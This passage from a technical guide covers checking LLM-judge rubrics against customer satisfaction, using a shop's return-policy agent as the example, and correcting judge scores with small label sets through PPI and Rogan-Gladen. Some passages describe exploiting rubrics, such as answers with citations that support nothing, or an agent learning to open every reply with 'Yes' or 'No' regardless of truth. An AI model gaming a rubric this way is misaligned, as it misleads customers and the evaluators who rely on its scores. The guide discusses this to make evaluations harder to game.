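3. For a new conversation, it decides whether each sign is present and, if so, how strongly it affects satisfaction from 1 to 10. The overall score is the total for satisfaction minus the total for dissatisfaction.

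SPUR learned from about 400 rated Bing Copilot conversations and predicted users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings with an F1 score of 75.4%. GPT-4 scored 68.3% when asked directly and 57.7% when given a list of hand-picked features. A simple regression on numerical representations of the text reached 73.3%, so SPUR's main advantage is that people can read its criteria.

The criteria also differed between products, so one company's list may not work for another. In a set of booking conversations, eight of the ten signs of dissatisfaction were not on the list for Copilot. Copilot's users often complained about inaccurate information, while users of the booking agent were more often dissatisfied because it lacked initiative or because they had to settle for a less preferred option. On three other datasets, replacing Copilot's criteria with ones learned from the target data improved F1 by 9%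 to 21%.

Many of SPUR's criteria describe the user's behaviour, so its output needs work before a judge can use it as a rubric. "The user thanks the agent" is a good sign that an answer worked, but it doesn't show why, and a judge can't apply it to a test answer that no customer has seen. The team has to go back to the conversations behind each sign and identify what the agent did. For example, customers may keep rephrasing their question because the agent lists the rules without applying them to their order.

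Later methods share this limit. *WildFeedback* (2024) looks for signs of satisfaction in users' messages, such as thanks, praise and compliance with advice. GPT-4 identified these signs with 91.7% accuracy, although its precision and recall were only about 73%. When people explained their labels, they often gave factual problems as a reason for dissatisfaction. *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval* (2025) has a model write five messages that a user might send if a given criterion applied, as examples of what to look for.

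*Using LLMs to Investigate Correlations of Conversational Follow-up Queries with User Satisfaction* (2024) classifies the reasons people continue a conversation with a search engine. Its classifier was right 73% of the time, and the researchers applied it to 2,061 logged exchanges. These reasons matter because a follow-up can express curiosity or frustration.

These methods recover complaints that thumbs miss. In a week of live Copilot traffic, Lin and colleagues found that users gave more of their positive feedback through thumbs and more of their negative feedback in words, so a sample built only from thumbs could contain too few dissatisfied users. *CAUSE* notes that standard datasets of satisfaction with task-oriented systems are also heavily skewed towards satisfied users. A team can read extra low-rated conversations, but it should restore the natural proportions before calculating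 any correlations, because an excess of extreme cases usually inflates the correlations.

### Changing one quality at a time

Logs can't fully separate qualities that usually occur together, so the team can edit real answers to change only one quality, then measure how the edit affects the judge's scores and customers' preferences. Soumik used 375 controlled pairs of this kind to study judges. Collecting people's choices on the same pairs also tests whether the rubric matches what they value.

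Score changes and preferences are in different units, so the team can convert both to the share of pairs in which the edited version wins, counting a tie as half a win. Suppose it makes four edits to each of 100 answers and gets these results:

| Edit | Judge scores the edited version higher | Customers prefer the edited version |
|---|---|---|
| Add a polite opening and closing | 80% | 35% |
| Remove headings and bullet points | 20% | 48% |
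| Put the direct answer first | 50% | 78% |
| Remove the 30-day rule | 5% | 15% |

The rubric overrates openings, closings and headings, and gives no credit for directness. It treats the missing rule much as customers do. With 100 pairs, each percentage has a margin of error of up to 10 points, so the 48% for headings is consistent with customers not caring about them. The judge's scores on each dimension also show where the problem is. If adding an opening and closing raises the empathy score as well as the structure score, removing the structure dimension alone won't fix the problem.

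The team should check each edit, because padding an answer can add a useful fact and shortening it can remove one. The team should also have the judge score some unedited answers twice to see how much scores change by chance. People comparing two versions should see them in random order.

People who compare answers in a survey aren't trying to return a parcel, so they may be more patient with a long reply than a real customer. For harmless edits, an A/B test on live conversations gives better evidence than a survey. The team shouldn't remove necessary facts from answers to real customers, but it can test those edits with people who have read the policy, since others may not notice what is missing.

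### Dropping dimensions from the score

The team can test whether a badly chosen dimension affects any decision by removing one dimension at a time, rescaling the other weights and checking whether the agent versions change rank. It should repeat this on random resamples of the conversations, because two versions with nearly equal scores may switch order by chance.

DeShong and colleagues ran a similar check on the choice between two models for their dental coach. One model led in 29 of 35 combinations of judge and metric, but no metric met their rule, which required a clear difference in the same direction from several judges. Part of the lead also came from the other model's answers that had been cut off. They therefore describe their choice as a "lean".

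Dropping one dimension at a time can miss a bias that several dimensions share. Answer B beats Answer A by 4.75 to 3.5 on the full headphones rubric, and it still wins whichever one of the four dimensions the team removes. It also wins without both structure and empathy, by 4.5 to 4. A comes out ahead only when the team also removes completeness, which leaves accuracy alone, where A scores 5 and B scores 4. The team should also drop dimensions in groups, using the edited answers to find the dimensions whose scores rise together.

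If the ranking changes, the decision depends on those dimensions, but the team still doesn't know which ranking is right. If customers have already rated both versions in an A/B test, the team can check which set of dimensions ranks the versions in the same order as the customers' ratings. With only two or three versions, though, several sets will probably match that order by chance.

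## Rewriting and reweighting the rubric

Once the shop's team knows which dimensions don't match what its customers value, it can start repairing the rubric. Deleting a dimension takes minutes, while fitting weights to customers' ratings requires a few hundred rated conversations, so it makes sense to try the quicker repairs first.

### Deleting and merging dimensions

Structure should be the first dimension dropped from the rubric, because it doesn't please or protect customers. If the team has stored each dimension's score separately, it only has to set the weight for structure to zero and rescale the other weights.

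Removing a few criteria from a long rubric can often do little harm. In *CDRRM*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied a public collection of rubrics in which most examples had at least seven criteria. They deleted a few at random and retrained a model that predicts which of two answers people prefer. Its accuracy never fell more than 0.42 points below the original 95.65%. The criteria evidently overlapped a lot, although the model may also have been relying mostly on the answers.

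*PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026), a method from Amazon for finding, auditing and repairing rubrics, has a useful test for merging criteria. It merges two only if no answer could score high on one and low on the other. Completeness and thoroughness would probably merge, but completeness and structure would not, since an answer can cover everything in one unbroken block of text. The merged criterion also needs a new weight. If completeness, depth and thoroughness each had 20% and the merged criterion gets 60%, it counts for as much of the score as the three did before.

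Empathy is a harder case because customers may value courtesy. The team could remove empathy from the composite score and have the judge check only whether a reply is rude or dismissive, which answers A and B would both pass.

### Adding directness

With structure and empathy gone, B still beats A by 4.5 to 4, because the rubric gives no credit for answering the question. Adding directness costs more than deleting a dimension, since someone has to define it and the judge has to score the old answers again. The team might change the rubric like this:

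```
Accuracy      (unchanged)
Completeness  (unchanged)
Directness    1: never answers the question
              2: answers it vaguely, or only after other material
              5: answers it clearly in the first sentence

CHECKS (answer "yes" or "no")
False claim   Does any statement contradict the evidence?
Rudeness      Is the answer rude or dismissive?
```

Answer A opens with "No", so it gets 5 for directness. Answer B gets 2 because it first thanks the customer and then says only that the headphones "may" be ineligible. Answer C, which wrongly allows 60 days, can also get 5 if it opens with a clear "Yes".

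| Dimension | Weight | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.5 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Directness | 0.3 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Completeness | 0.2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Composite | | 4.6 | 3.6 | 3.0 |

The weights of 0.5 for accuracy, 0.3 for directness and 0.2 for completeness are only illustrative and aren't based on customer data. To justify the last two, the team would need a few hundred rated conversations in which, among customers with similar questions, a point of directness raised ratings 1.5 times as much as a point of completeness (by 0.12 and 0.08 stars, for example). The ratio would also have to hold in conversations left out of the calculation. Ratings can't justify the weight for accuracy, because the team would need to know how many returns the shop refused after bad advice and what each one cost.

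The ranking of A and B depends little on the exact weights. A scores one point higher than B on accuracy and three higher on directness, but two lower on completeness. A therefore wins whenever completeness has less than a third of the weight, however the team divides the rest. Even with equal weights, A wins by 4.33 to 3.67. Equal weights aren't a safe choice, though, because they also give C 3.67, the same score as B.

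### Replacing vague wording

In an example from Roy and colleagues, a judge told to reward "helpful, factual, and clear" answers may give a high score to a fluent reply that invents a 60-day return window. The rubric-writing prompt in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) bans words such as "good" and "high-quality" and calls for single criteria with a clear line between pass and fail.

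Pathak's *Calibrating Scores of LLM-as-a-Judge* describes how the web-hosting company GoDaddy does this for its own agents. One question is whether a generated website shows the business's opening hours correctly. Another is whether the user rewrote any part of a social media post the agent drafted, which gives the rubric some evidence of user satisfaction.

PReMISE has a fixed list of seven edits. The examples below apply them to the shop.

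| Edit | Example |
|---|---|
| State when a criterion applies | Score empathy only if the customer reports a problem |
| State what earns no credit | Ignore rules that don't apply to this order |
| Cap a score | Accuracy can't exceed 2 if any statement contradicts the policy |
| Split a criterion | Replace "helpful and accurate" with two criteria |
| Name something observable | Replace "clear" with "answers the question in the first sentence" |
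| Describe a known trick | Quoting the policy without applying it doesn't count as explaining it |
| Stop other scores offsetting a failure | If accuracy is below 3, the total can't exceed 2 |

The team can make these edits by hand or use an optimiser, as Nubank did. Either way the rubric tends to grow, so PReMISE limits each criterion to at most 150 words and at most two clauses about what earns no credit.

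The drawback of precise wording is that it also shows an agent exactly what to imitate. Roy and colleagues had a model write answers that would score well on a criterion while defeating its purpose. This worked in 46.4% of attempts against their own detailed criteria and 33.0% against a set of four broad ones. For instance, a criterion that asked for claims based on evidence led to answers with citations that supported nothing. An agent trained on the shop's directness score could similarly learn to open every reply with "Yes" or "No", whether or not that answer was true.

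### Caps and gates

C is worse than useless to the customer, but its score of 3.0 makes it look mediocre. The software can fix this by capping the composite at 2 whenever the judge finds a false claim, which lowers C to 2.0 and leaves A and B unchanged. It's better to put this rule in the software than in the prompt, because the team can then see both the capped and uncapped scores and change the limit without running the judge again.

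*From Structure to Validity* (2026) instead combines criteria with a soft minimum, which stays close to the lowest score. One common version is:

S = −ln((e^(−s₁) + … + e^(−sₖ)) / k)

On the three dimensions above, this gives A 3.9, B 2.9 and C 2.1. The order is right, but A's score falls below its plain average of 4.3 because the answer is brief. A soft minimum suits a rubric in which every criterion is essential. The shop wants only false claims to pull a score below its average, so a cap is the better choice.

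Capped scores can still hide errors when the team averages them over many conversations. Suppose the current agent makes a false claim in 2% of its answers and averages 4.0 on the rest, while a new version makes a false claim in 6% and averages 4.2 on the rest. If every answer with a false claim gets the capped score of 2, the overall averages are 3.96 and 4.07, so the new version scores higher even though it makes false claims three times as often.

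A gate prevents this. The team reports the share of failing answers separately from the average score, and doesn't release a version if that share is above a fixed limit, however high the average. Safety and privacy rules need gates too.

The team has to choose the gates itself, because it can't infer them from people's preferences. Roy and colleagues say PReMISE can't learn safety minimums or other rules that should override preferences. A gate also makes the judge's mistakes more serious, since one wrong "yes" can fail a perfect answer. Someone should read a sample of both failures and passes before the team relies on the pass rate.

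### Fitting weights to users' ratings

If the rubric has three or four dimensions, the team can get new weights from the regression it already ran to diagnose the rubric. It drops the control variables, keeps the weights on the dimensions, and divides each weight by their sum. If accuracy gets a negative weight, the team should set a fixed weight for it as a matter of policy, so that the rubric doesn't reward false answers, and use the ratings to divide the remaining weight among the other dimensions.

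*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that new weights help. In the study, 21 LLM judges compared about 50,000 pairs of answers on 87 attributes, such as clarity and level of detail, and also picked the better answer overall. When two judges picked different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how much each attribute mattered.

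Cao and colleagues kept the attribute verdicts and fitted new weights to each dataset's labels. Average agreement with held-out labels rose from 66.48% to 71.97%, with gains for all 21 judges. About a quarter of the average gain depended on one dataset in which style alone was almost enough to predict the right label. The labels came from people, AI models and benchmark rules, so the study shows that reweighting can bring a judge closer to a chosen standard, but not that customers would be happier with the result.

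A team could also describe the criteria and let the judge combine them into one score. Pathak prefers this, arguing that a model can weigh how criteria interact. Cao and colleagues tested a similar approach by giving four judges the six most important attributes as a written rubric. Fitted weights on the same six attributes did better with three of the judges and 0.07 points worse with the fourth. Another advantage of fitted weights is that anyone can read them.

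A team without any ratings could ask a model which criteria matter more. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) does this for every pair of criteria and turns the answers into weights, which improved accuracy at predicting preferences by up to 5.79% over equal weights. The weights are still a model's guesses about importance. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) starts from the problem that judges are less reliable on subjective criteria such as tone than on checkable ones such as format. Giving the less reliable criteria less weight reduces noise, but customers may still care more about tone than format.

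If a shop's dimensions explain little of the variation in its ratings, customers may be responding to something the rubric leaves out. Something similar happened when Rao and Callison-Burch used regression to recover the points that teaching assistants had given for each criterion when marking students' answers. The criteria explained at least 98.5% of the variation in marks on three questions but only 54.2% on the fourth, where the assistants had given some students full marks without ticking any criteria and had adjusted other marks by hand.

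### LLM-Rubric and its successors

*LLM-Rubric*, a method that Microsoft researchers published in 2024, goes further than one set of weights. It predicts how satisfied each individual rater will be:

1. The researchers write eight narrow questions about a conversation, covering matters such as conciseness and citations, and a ninth about overall satisfaction. Most have answers from 1 to 4.
2. The judge answers each question separately. The method records the probability of every answer, such as 10% for a 2 and 60% for a 3, instead of keeping only the likeliest.
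3. A small neural network takes in all these probabilities and predicts how a particular rater would answer.
4. The network first learns to predict the raters' answers to all nine questions, then trains further on satisfaction alone.
5. The predicted score is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by their predicted probabilities.

Leaving out constant terms, the network for rater a is:

z₁ = σ((W₁ + W₁ᵃ)x)

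z₂ = σ((W₂ + W₂ᵃ)z₁)

p = softmax((V + Vᵃ)z₂)

Here x holds the judge's probabilities, σ is a function that lets the network learn curved relationships, and softmax turns the result into probabilities that add up to 1. All raters share W₁, W₂ and V. The terms marked a correct for an individual rater, who may be unusually generous or care more than others about citations.

LLM-Rubric trained its network on 741 ratings of artificial conversations about Microsoft's cloud service, then tested it on 223 real conversations, which the raters had held themselves. Always guessing the average rating gave a typical error of 0.82 points. Asking the judge directly about satisfaction was worse, with an error of 0.90 even after averaging over the judge's probabilities. LLM-Rubric's error was 0.42.

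That figure may be wrong. The predictions had a correlation of only 0.35 with the ratings, and with ratings this spread out, that should leave an error of at least about 0.76. The correlation and the reported error can't both be right if they describe the same predictions. The comparison between versions of the method may be more dependable. Removing the corrections for individual raters raised the error from 0.422 to 0.60, more than any other change, while removing the question about redundancy raised it only to 0.424.

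The judge was GPT-3.5, which is long out of date, and later methods require less input from the team. *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a model to write the criteria too, adds existing metrics from a library of 48, and fits the weights to about 80 ratings or other signals from people. It uses partial least squares, which finds the mix of scores that varies most closely with the ratings and handles many overlapping criteria better than ordinary regression.

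One test compared AutoMetrics scores with real behaviour, namely whether programmers accepted a suggested code edit. The measure was Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair and 0 when they are unrelated. With Qwen3-32B as the judge, AutoMetrics reached 0.145 and a plain LLM judge 0.025, so the method helped but was still a weak guide to any single edit. On travel plans, AutoMetrics scored 0.365 with Qwen3-32B. With GPT-4o-mini it scored −0.034, below the plain judge's 0.199. The travel test had only 72 plans, and the margins of error were wide.

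Combining the scores of several judges may not require a neural network. In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025), a small network combined the scores of ten judges and explained 57.8% of the variation in preferences. A model that added up a separate curve for each judge explained 57.5%, and a team can plot those curves to check whether they make sense.

### Mining criteria from people's choices

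A team can look for criteria in records of which of two answers people preferred. PReMISE starts with 1,000 such pairs. For each pair, a model lists 5 to 15 qualities on which the answers differ and scores both answers on each quality. The method then groups similar qualities, merges those that pass the test described earlier, and keeps about 20 that came up often and differ from one another. One criterion it found is that an answer should give its main conclusion before any explanation, which is almost exactly the directness that the shop's rubric lacked.

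PReMISE then audits the rubric in four ways:

- structure: whether each criterion covers one behaviour, avoids contradicting itself, and is concrete enough to apply
- reliability: whether scores stay the same across judges, repeated runs and rewordings
- preference fit: whether the criteria reflect what people chose
- robustness: how often an answer written to exploit a criterion gets at least 7 out of 10

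None of the six methods that Roy and colleagues compared did best on all four. High agreement between judges didn't mean that a rubric was hard to exploit.

To better match people's preferences, PReMISE removes criteria that distinguish between answers but don't predict which one people will choose. For example, most pairs of answers differ in length, but if people prefer the longer one only half the time, a length criterion adds noise. Choosing criteria this way raised the judges' accuracy at predicting preferences from 65.0% to 68.6%.

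The gain from repairing the rubric is less impressive than it sounds, because judges with no rubric did about as well. With one prompt format, DeepSeek-V3 scored 67.8% without a rubric and 68.6% with the repaired one, and Qwen3-32B scored 66.4% without and 65.8% with. The original mined rubric had made the judges worse, and the repair mostly reversed that. A team should therefore always include a judge without a rubric in its comparison. Most of the gain also came from UltraFeedback, a dataset whose preferences come from an AI model. DeepSeek-V3 improved there by 9.3 points, compared with 1.0 to 1.8 on the other three datasets.

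To improve robustness, PReMISE shows a model bad answers that passed a criterion and good answers that failed it, then has the model rewrite the criterion using the seven edits. PReMISE keeps a new version only if fewer bad answers pass and the judges' scores stay about as consistent. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 46.4% to 36.0%, while agreement between judges barely changed (0.531 to 0.519, where 1 is perfect). Accuracy at predicting preferences stayed the same, so this repair makes a rubric harder to exploit without bringing it closer to what people want. The exact rates are uncertain because people confirmed only 16 of the 22 exploits that the checking model flagged in a small sample.

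### Too few ratings

Fitted weights can seem to predict satisfaction by chance. If k dimensions are unrelated to satisfaction, a regression on n conversations will still appear to explain about k/(n − 1) of the variation in ratings. Seven dimensions and 60 conversations give 12%, or a correlation of 0.34. Three dimensions and 300 conversations give 1%, or a correlation of 0.10.

Cao and colleagues found that reweighting is less risky with more labels. Fitted weights made two of four judges worse with 32 labels per dataset but improved all four with 128. In a separate test with nine judges, the gains levelled off at 128 to 256 labels. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) points out that a team needs labels both to fit a more complicated method and to check that it works. A shop with 60 ratings should probably keep its weights simple and focus on deleting, adding and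 rewording dimensions. The matchmaking study shows the danger of reweighting from little data, since its new weights came from a tiny pilot and cut the dimension that later predicted sales best.

With more ratings, the team can set aside a third of the conversations and adopt the new weights only if they beat the old ones on that third. It should put all of a customer's conversations on the same side of the split. If it tries ten sets of weights on the same third and picks the best, it needs another batch of ratings for a fair test.

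### Customers who want different things

A single set of weights describes an average customer, whose preferences may not match those of any real customer. If an extra point of detail raises ratings by 0.3 stars for half the customers and lowers them by 0.3 for the other half, the fitted weight will be zero, even though detail matters to all of them.

People seem to differ more in their priorities than in what they notice. Cao and colleagues showed seven people 21 pairs of answers on which LLM judges had disagreed. The participants agreed with one another on 92.8% of comparisons of single attributes but on only 57.6% of overall choices. The set was small and hand-picked. Better instructions for the judge wouldn't settle a disagreement about priorities.

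Some methods build a rubric for each person. *PrefDisco* (2025) rewrites the levels of a dimension to match what the user wants, so a 5 for terminology means simple words for one person and technical words for another. *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation* (2026) learns criteria from each user's past writing or reviews. An ordinary judge given the same history did reasonably well on product reviews, but on another writing task it scored the user's own text below a model's generic text.

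Users also differ in how they use star ratings. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) converts the judge's scores to the range of ratings each user has given before, while keeping their order. A user who never gives more than 4 stars then doesn't appear dissatisfied for that reason alone.

Most of the shop's customers contact it only once or twice, so it has too little history to fit weights for each customer. It can still fit separate weights for yes-or-no questions and for repair problems, where a customer may want every step. Separate rubrics are justified only if the weights differ clearly and the difference holds in new conversations. The gates should be the same for everyone, including a customer who would have preferred to be told, incorrectly, that the limit was 60 days.

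### Weights for a new agent

Weights can also go out of date when the agent changes. In the datasets Cao and colleagues used, wordier answers tended to be preferred in Nectar and rejected in PPE Best-of-K. A team that took its weights from one dataset would have penalised the better answers in the other. The PARADISE paper gave the same warning.

There are two likely reasons. First, if an agent is almost always accurate, the fitted weight for accuracy will be close to zero, so it would barely penalize a cheaper model that makes more mistakes. Second, the effect of a quality can depend on how much of it the replies already have. An extra sentence may help an agent that writes two-line replies but annoy the customers of one that writes 200 words.

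LLM-Rubric was tested only on the topics it had learned from, and it warns that the learned relationship between rubric scores and user ratings may also break once people design answers to score well. The shop should therefore collect ratings from several versions of its agent before fitting weights, including both short and long replies. When it changes the model behind the agent, it can test the old weights against equal weights on the first hundred or so new ratings. If the old weights no longer do better, it can reasonably use equal weights with the same gates until it has more ratings.

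## Correcting reported scores with a small set of user labels

Even with a better rubric, the shop's judge will pass some answers that customers dislike and fail some that they like. The team can still use this judge to report customer satisfaction honestly if it measures the judge's error on a small sample of customer-labelled answers and adjusts the judge's average score to correct for it.

Suppose the judge passes or fails each conversation, and 200 customers have said whether they were satisfied:

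| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 118 | 6 | 124 |
| Not satisfied | 42 | 34 | 76 |
| Total | 160 | 40 | 200 |

The team also has 20,000 conversations that no customer has rated, and the judge passes 82% of them. Reporting that 82% of customers are satisfied would be a mistake, because the judge passed 80% of the labelled sample but only 62% of those customers were satisfied.

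### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which statisticians introduced in 2023, corrects the judge's average by the average gap between customers and the judge. Let Y be 1 for a satisfied customer and f be 1 for a pass, with 0 otherwise. In any group of conversations, the mean of Y equals the mean of f plus the mean of Y − f. The team calculates the first part from the large pool and estimates the second from the labelled sample:

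estimate = mean of f in the pool + mean of (Y − f) in the labelled sample

In this example, that is 0.82 + (0.62 − 0.80) = 0.64, or 64%. The formula also works with star ratings and graded judge scores if both use the same scale. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) presents a software library that applies the formula to whole conversations and multi-step agent runs.

A tuned version, PPI++, lets the team rely less on a weak judge:

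estimate = mean of Y in the sample + λ × (mean of f in the pool − mean of f in the sample)

With λ = 1 this is the original formula, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge. If the team chose the labelled conversations at random, the difference in brackets is zero on average, so any fixed λ gives an unbiased estimate. The choice affects only the variance, which for n labelled and N unlabelled conversations is:

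Var(Y)/n + λ²Var(f)(1/n + 1/N) − 2λCov(Y, f)/n

Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives the best value:

λ = Cov(Y, f) / Var(f) × N / (N + n)

For pass/fail verdicts, the first fraction is the satisfaction rate among passes minus the rate among fails. Here the difference is 118/160 − 6/40 = 0.59, so λ is 0.58 and the tuned estimate is 63%.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

The other main method dates from 1978, when Rogan and Gladen showed how to estimate the share of positive cases from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to LLM judges. It uses two rates from the labelled sample:

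- sensitivity, q₁: the share of satisfied customers whose conversations the judge passes (118/124 = 0.952)
- specificity, q₀: the share of dissatisfied customers whose conversations it fails (34/76 = 0.447)

If a share θ of all customers are satisfied, the judge's pass rate p comes from correct passes and mistaken ones:

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

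With p = 0.82, the estimate is 0.267/0.399, or 67%. When the judge passes satisfied and dissatisfied customers' conversations almost equally often, the denominator is close to zero, and small errors in the measured rates produce large errors in the estimate.

### Why the two methods disagree

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 82% | 81.5% to 82.5% |
| 200 labels alone | 62% | 55% to 69% |
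| PPI | 64% | 58% to 70% |
| Tuned PPI | 63% | 57% to 69% |
| Rogan-Gladen | 67% | 56% to 78% |

All three corrections start from the 62% satisfaction rate in the labelled sample and raise it because the judge passes 82% of answers in the pool but 80% in the sample. PPI adds the full two-point difference, and tuned PPI adds 1.2 points. Rogan-Gladen adds five points, because each extra point of satisfaction raises this judge's pass rate by only 0.4 points.

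PPI assumes that the labelled conversations are a random sample of all conversations, so satisfaction in the sample and the pool can differ only by chance. With 200 cases, a two-point difference in pass rates could easily arise by chance. Rogan-Gladen allows satisfaction to differ between the sample and the pool but assumes that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both.

If the team chose the 200 customers at random and nearly all of them replied, tuned PPI is the better choice. Rogan-Gladen may be better if dissatisfied customers are more likely to reply, provided the judge makes the same mistakes on conversations with and without a reply. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) tested this by changing the share of positive labels in the labelled sample while keeping it at about 51% in the test set. Rogan-Gladen's average error stayed below 0.7 points.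 The paper's own method, which needs a representative sample as PPI does, was off by 14 points when 30% or 70% of the labels in the sample were positive.

Customers who reply may also differ in ways that change the judge's error rates. For example, they may have had longer conversations, as the OpenHands users who left ratings did. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) extends PPI to samples that differ from the pool in recorded features such as length, but no formula can adjust for differences the team hasn't recorded.

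### How many labels a judge can save

In the shop's example, the judge barely improves on the labels alone. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for the number of labels that would be equally precise without a judge:

effective labels = n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N))

Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the labels, and N is the total number of conversations. The shop's judge has a correlation of 0.48, so its 200 labels are as informative as about 260 labels without the judge. Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4, which makes the labels as informative as roughly 1.5 times as many, and considers a judge with a ρ² below 0.2 not worth using.

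Many judges fall far below that threshold when the labels come from users. The best LLM judge of OpenHands sessions had a correlation of 0.23 with users' ratings, so combining its scores with 200 user labels would give about the same precision as 211 labels alone. Chen, Malhotra and colleagues report that PPI made their intervals nearly 40% narrower than a standard A/B test did. By this formula, their random forest's correlation of 0.29 should narrow the intervals by only about 4%, so the larger figure is hard to explain.

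A test with real users' choices also found little gain in precision. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used about 1,400 visitors' votes from Chatbot Arena on three pairs of models. For each pair, the researchers treated a random 10% of the votes as labels and had GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.2 judge the rest, repeating this 1,000 times.

In three of the six combinations of judge and model pair, the 90% interval from raw verdicts never contained the true win rate. Tuned PPI intervals contained it about 90% of the time and were 27 to 30 points wide. Rogan-Gladen intervals were 76 to 96 points wide, too wide to be useful. The correction removed the judges' bias, but a team would have done at least as well using only the 41 to 49 labelled votes, which would have given intervals about 25 points wide.

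### Checking the correction on each new version

The gap between customers and the judge can change when the agent changes, for example if its answers become warmer and the judge overvalues warmth. Causal Judge Evaluation (CJE), Landesberg and Narayan's method, includes a check for this:

1. The team labels a small share of the current version's answers and fits a curve that converts judge scores into expected labels. The curve never falls as the judge's score rises. A variant also takes the answer's length into account.
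2. It applies the curve to the judge's scores for a new version.
3. It labels 50 to 200 of the new version's answers and tests whether the labels differ from the converted scores on average. If they do, it fits a new curve or stops reporting a satisfaction level for that version.

Landesberg and Narayan tried CJE on five chatbot versions answering 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4.1 nano was the judge, and GPT-5 was the "oracle", whose scores counted as the truth. The experiment shows that CJE can convert a cheap model's scores into estimates of an expensive model's scores, but it doesn't test how well either model's scores match users' opinions.

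In 50 runs, none of the 95% intervals on the raw judge scores contained the oracle's average. Thousands of scores make an interval very narrow, so even a modest bias puts the true value outside it. With CJE's correction, about 95% of intervals contained the oracle's average.

The correction made less difference to the ranking of versions. Raw scores put 90.9% of pairs in the right order, compared with 94.4% after calibration with length. One of the five versions was deliberately unhelpful, which made some of these comparisons easy.

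The unhelpful version was also the only one to fail the check. Its converted scores were 31 points too high on a scale of 0 to 100. A second run of the original model, a larger model, and a version with a different prompt all passed.

Smaller shifts are much harder to detect. If labels vary around the converted scores as much as in the shop's example, a check with 100 labels will miss a five-point shift nearly 80% of the time. Errors can also cancel out and leave an average gap of zero, for example when scores are too high for answers about returns and too low for answers about deliveries.

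This matters most when two versions are close. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that even a modest leftover bias can then make the wrong model appear better. It recommends reporting the judge's error rates separately for each model and justifying any correction that several models share. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026), for example, uses LLM judges in a test that compares two models and assumes that the judge is equally accurate on both models' answers. A judge that favours longer answers breaks that assumption if one model writes more than the other.

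### A length bias that hid an improvement

Arawjo's paper introduces evalstats, a Python toolkit that applies PPI to comparisons between versions. In one worked example, a student adds two dozen rules for plainer writing to the prompt of an AI tool that gives feedback on practice job interviews. The student runs both versions of the tool on 60 practice sessions and has an LLM judge score the feedback out of 25.

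The judge scores the plainer version 0.08 points lower (95% interval −1.15 to 0.98), so the change seems not to have improved the feedback. The student then scores 15 randomly chosen items from each version without knowing which version produced them. With those labels, evalstats estimates that the plainer version is 1.43 points better (0.53 to 2.32). The judge had been giving longer feedback higher scores, and the new rules made the feedback shorter.

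Arawjo generated the scores for this case, setting the true improvement at 1.5 points and choosing a length bias that almost cancelled it. The case shows that PPI can correct a length bias the team hasn't noticed, because the gap between the judge's scores and the labels differs for each version. Applying the same correction to both versions would have left the difference between them at −0.08. Over 60 simulated samples, the corrected estimates averaged 1.46, but the verdict changed in only about 63% of them. The case doesn't show that users prefer plainer writing, since the scores are simulated and the labels represent the developer's opinion.

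A second case uses real essays by students learning English. Six LLM judges scored 860 essays on four topics, and their average scores agreed well with those of trained human raters (weighted kappa 0.66 on 120 essays). A standard test on the judges' scores found a significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002). The human scores for all 860 essays showed no significant difference (p = 0.47). The PPI-corrected test also found none (p = 0.31), although it used human scores for only the 120 essays.

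Judge scores can need correction even when they agree well with human scores. In Arawjo's simulations with 1-to-5 scores, uncorrected judge scores produced the most false findings when agreement with humans was between 0.80 and 0.90. This is probably because even a small bias looks statistically significant when a judge has little random error.

Arawjo advises teams to label at least 30 randomly chosen items per version and never to correct scores with fewer than 15. Teams shouldn't use those items to tune the judge. The shop's team can't correct scores with the ratings it used to fit its rubric weights, because the judge would look more accurate on those conversations than it is elsewhere.

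### Rescaling individual scores

Some corrections change each score instead of the average. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*, use quantile matching, which gives the judge's scores the same distribution as people's ratings. Suppose 30% of the judge's scores are 3 or lower, and 30% of people's ratings are 2 or lower. The method then turns the judge's 3 into a 2. In symbols, a judge score j becomes:

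g(j) = F_H⁻¹(F_J(j))

F_J(j) is the share of the judge's scores at or below j, and F_H⁻¹ finds the human rating at the same percentile.

On five datasets of human ratings, quantile matching reduced the judges' typical error from about 0.77 to 0.53 points on a five-point scale. The share of scores that exactly matched the human rating rose from about 42% to 55%. But the median rank correlation with human ratings stayed at 0.494. Quantile matching can't reverse the order of two answers that the judge ranked wrongly.

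Matching the distributions also proves little about the judge. Quantile matching ignores which human rating belongs to which answer, so it could give even random scores the same distribution as human ratings. A team should check the rank correlation first and fit a separate conversion for each task. On BiGGen Bench, where the scoring criteria change from one question to the next, none of the methods that Subasic and colleagues tested worked well.

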